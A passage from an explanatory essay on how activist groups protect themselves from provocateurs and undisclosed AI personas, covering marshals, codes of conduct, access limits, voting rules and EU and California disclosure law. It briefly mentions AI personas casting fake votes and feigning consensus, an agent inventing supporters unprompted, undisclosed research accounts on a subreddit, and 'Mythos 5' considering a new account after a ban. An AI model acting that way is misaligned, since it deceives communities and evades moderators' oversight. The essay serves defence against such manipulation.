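Activists have also protected themselves without identifying infiltrators, by setting rules for everyone's behavior and limiting what any one person controls. They then treat a provocateur the same way as a sincere member who does the same thing. A group can also use this approach when it can't tell whether a person or software runs an account.

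### Nonviolent discipline and marshals

Hartford (2020), a veteran of the American civil rights movement, describes how organisers prepared for provocateurs in the 1960s and 1970s. They repeatedly said in public that they were committed to nonviolence, and restated it when they called each protest. They trained marshals to calm people down, surround anyone who became violent and push that person out if they could. If this failed, they asked their supporters to leave immediately, so that anyone still fighting was visibly acting alone.

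These rules protect a group's tactics. Hartford thinks very few provocateurs are police agents and most act on their own. If he is right, even a perfect method of finding agents would miss most troublemakers, but marshals can deal with troublemakers whether or not they are agents.

George Lakey led a Quaker peace group in Philadelphia during the Vietnam War. In Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs*, he recalls finding copied FBI documents on his desk. They showed that one of his staff had been reporting the group's plans for demonstrations. Lakey believes that trained peacekeepers with armbands had protected those demonstrations anyway. But the evidence he describes shows only reporting and no attempt to start violence, so the peacekeepers may never have faced a provocateur.

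Lakey also remembers a group of young white supporters of Black liberation who were strictly nonviolent but kept quiet about it because they didn't want to seem disloyal to the armed Black Panthers. Police broke into the leaders' apartment, allegedly planted dynamite in the refrigerator, and then claimed to have found it there. The raid virtually destroyed the group. A public commitment to nonviolence might have made the charge harder to believe, though it would not have kept the police out.

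Some activists reject a single rule for everyone and defend a "diversity of tactics". Hartford replies that when fifty people start fights in a nonviolent march of a thousand, they take over the other marchers' message. His argument is good when a march's organisers announced the rules beforehand, but it applies less well to a whole movement, where nobody may have the authority to set rules. Hartford concedes that his methods need leaders whom people accept, and that organising protests anonymously online may make this harder to achieve.

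In an online group, moderators can do some of a marshal's work. If an account urges people to bring petrol bombs, a moderator can remove it without deciding whether it belongs to an angry teenager, a police officer or an AI agent. But "Anna" did much of her work on Eric McDavid in private messages, which no moderator would have seen, so members would need to tell someone when a private contact suggests a crime. The operator of a banned account can also open another, as Mythos 5 considered doing.

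### Codes of conduct

A written code can cover behaviour that is harmful but not violent. Sterling recommends basing the rules on what provocateurs typically do. When someone breaks a rule, the group cites it and removes the person without calling them an infiltrator.

Codes like this mainly protect trust. If the San Diego activists had agreed to take suspicions privately to two named people first, anyone at the meeting could have objected that the informant's remark about the draft counsellor broke that rule, even without knowing who the informant worked for.

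A code should restrict conduct more than opinion. The labour organiser A.J. Muste once chaired a strike committee where one member kept arguing for violence. Muste investigated, found that someone was paying the man to do it, and exposed him. A rule against making such arguments would have removed him sooner, but it would also have silenced any honest striker who thought the union should defend itself.

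Infiltrators can also misuse a code of conduct. An AI persona could search a year of messages for small breaches and report every one the treasurer committed. Warnings for minor offences and a time limit on complaints would reduce the damage.

Sterling suggests that groups give useful jobs with little potential for harm, such as handing out flyers, to people they don't fully trust. An AI persona couldn't do this in person and would have to make an excuse, but so would a genuine member who is ill or lives far away.

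### Money, lists and passwords

Sterling also borrows a principle from computer security called "least privilege", which gives each person only the access their job requires. She applies it to office keys, money and the right to administer a forum. British officers who became treasurers would have learned less if someone else had kept the membership list.

This limits spying more directly than it limits steering, but it also helps protect trust, because the FBI's most damaging letters depended on private information. Whoever holds the group's passwords can also influence its goals and tactics by publishing statements in its name. An AI persona could administer a forum quite easily, though it would probably struggle to become a signatory on a bank account.

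Online groups can hide old messages from new members and use separate channels for separate jobs. Sterling warns that too much secrecy can sabotage a movement. Limits on access also need to apply to leaders, or one of them may learn everything, as Azef did.

### Decisions by known members

Collective decisions protect a group's goals, because even a respected infiltrator has only one vote. Malinovsky, for example, couldn't get the other Bolshevik deputies to walk out of the Duma. The protection fails if one operator can vote many times.

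Reddit cancels almost two million votes a day that it considers inauthentic, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). Many of those votes may be ordinary spam. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that people could mistake AI agents' likes and shares for genuine opinion.

Suppose that an online group has 30 real members and 10 AI personas, and that all the personas vote for a proposal. It needs 21 of the 40 votes, so it can pass with the support of only 11 real members while 19 oppose it. If only 15 real members vote, the support of 3 is enough. A two-thirds rule would raise the number of real members needed in a full vote from 11 to 17, which is a majority of the 30. But under that rule, if the personas all voted no, they would need only 4 real members to join them to defeat a proposal that the other 26 supported.

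Deciding who may vote therefore matters more than raising the threshold. A group could limit voting to people whom at least two members have met. A personhood credential would be a weaker test, since people can rent theirs out. The personas could still create a false impression of agreement during the discussion, so members might write down their own views before it starts.

Slower decisions give people time to ask one another privately what they think. A volunteer can also point to a fixed waiting period when people complain about delay, as "Jigar Kumar" did to Lasse Collin. But the pressure on Collin lasted for months, and an operator can keep software running for as long as they like. A group facing an eviction tomorrow can't wait a week, and if the rule exempts emergencies, an infiltrator has a reason to claim one.

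Members could also require an in-person meeting to ratify decisions about goals, large payments or risky actions. An AI persona couldn't attend, although a person relaying AI text could. No published study seems to have tested any of these voting rules against AI personas.

### The helpful drafter and declared AI tools

A polite participant that drafts every agenda breaks none of these rules, but verified members may vote on every item without noticing that a difficult question never appears. The simplest remedies are to rotate the drafting, let any member add an item, and make a known person responsible for each draft.

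A group can also use AI openly. A known member could run an assistant that takes minutes and translates. Its messages would carry a label, everyone could read its instructions, and it would have no vote. The group would then have less need for a stranger who is available at all hours. The assistant might still leave things out, and the company that supplies it might keep the group's messages.

Groups that allow declared tools can ban undeclared ones. Unlike a rule against urging violence, this ban works only if somebody notices the AI. r/changemyview's ban did not help its members spot the Zurich accounts. Once someone finds an account, though, the ban lets moderators remove it without proving what its operator wanted.

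### Power and newcomers

Rules like these can concentrate power, because the people who choose the marshals, interpret the code and decide who counts as a known member will probably be the founders and their friends. Newcomers may have to work for months without a vote, and people who can't travel may never get one. The rules may also protect infiltrators like Azef and Malinovsky, who would have passed any test of who was a known member.

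Hartford replies that a group without rules isn't equal either. The loudest, most charismatic or most threatening people dominate it, and nobody can hold them to account. Mickey Windecker's rise among the Denver protesters supports this. But the argument only justifies having some rules, and a founder can avoid accountability under a bad rule as easily as under no rules.

A newcomer who knows that two meetings and a month's wait will earn them a vote is better off than one who has to impress an inner circle. Short terms of office and a right of appeal make it harder for anyone to keep control. Members who can't travel could qualify by meeting somebody near their home. A small group may reasonably decide that it has nothing worth protecting this carefully, and restrict access only to its money and passwords.

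### The EU's duty to disclose AI

A group's own rules bind only its members, but some governments now require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Union's main rule, Article 50 of its AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. National authorities can already enforce the rule, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms.

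The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the law. The transparency duty covers bots on social media, and AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. A company that modifies someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, even if the model is open. The duty applies even when nobody intends to deceive, so it could cover an agent that invents supporters without being told to.

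This duty has several gaps. It doesn't cover a person who reviews AI text and sends it under their own name. It may not cover an account that only votes or clicks "like" either, because the Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange. The Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research. That exclusion might apply to a repeat of the Zurich experiment, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

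The exception for law enforcement is the most important gap for protest groups. It covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances, but it need not name the AI system. Public authorities other than the police may also qualify. A police force that used a persona only to record a lawful group's opinions should not qualify, but it might argue that it was preventing crimes at the next march. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, according to the text reproduced by ETO, an American research project.

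A separate duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such marks might expose a person relaying AI text, which the first duty can't do. The law exempts standard editing, so software should not flag a member who only used AI to correct their grammar. But police systems are exempt from this duty too, and an operator running an open model on a private computer might leave the mark out.

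### California's bot law

California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It therefore doesn't cover a persona that persuades a tenants' association to drop its demands. The law also requires an intention to mislead, so it would be hard to apply to someone whose agent invented supporters unprompted. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an operator who approves each message could argue that the account isn't a bot.

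A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose and to answer truthfully when asked. The existing law had no express enforcement mechanism, so amendments to the bill would have let the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a general duty to disclose would violate free speech rights. The committee thought this debatable, since a bot could still discuss anything once it had identified itself. Legislators held the bill in committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

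### Enforcement against a hidden operator

Platforms can act fastest because they control the accounts. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit has put an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts since 31 March 2026. Honest developers can register for the label, but operators who want to stay hidden won't. Users may then trust an unlabelled persona more because they expect bots to have labels.

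Reddit can remove an account without knowing who runs it, but the operator can try again. The law gives platforms little responsibility for finding the operator. California's bot law places no duty on platforms, and the European Commission doesn't consider a platform a user of an AI system if it merely carries other people's AI content. The Commission encourages platforms to help people detect such content, and other European laws may require more of them.

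European authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. Such a fine is a serious threat to a company that sells personas under its own name and has customers in Europe. The Act also covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, but a fine would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous person with a downloaded model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a protest group could report a suspicious account, but the authority would still have to find out who was running it.
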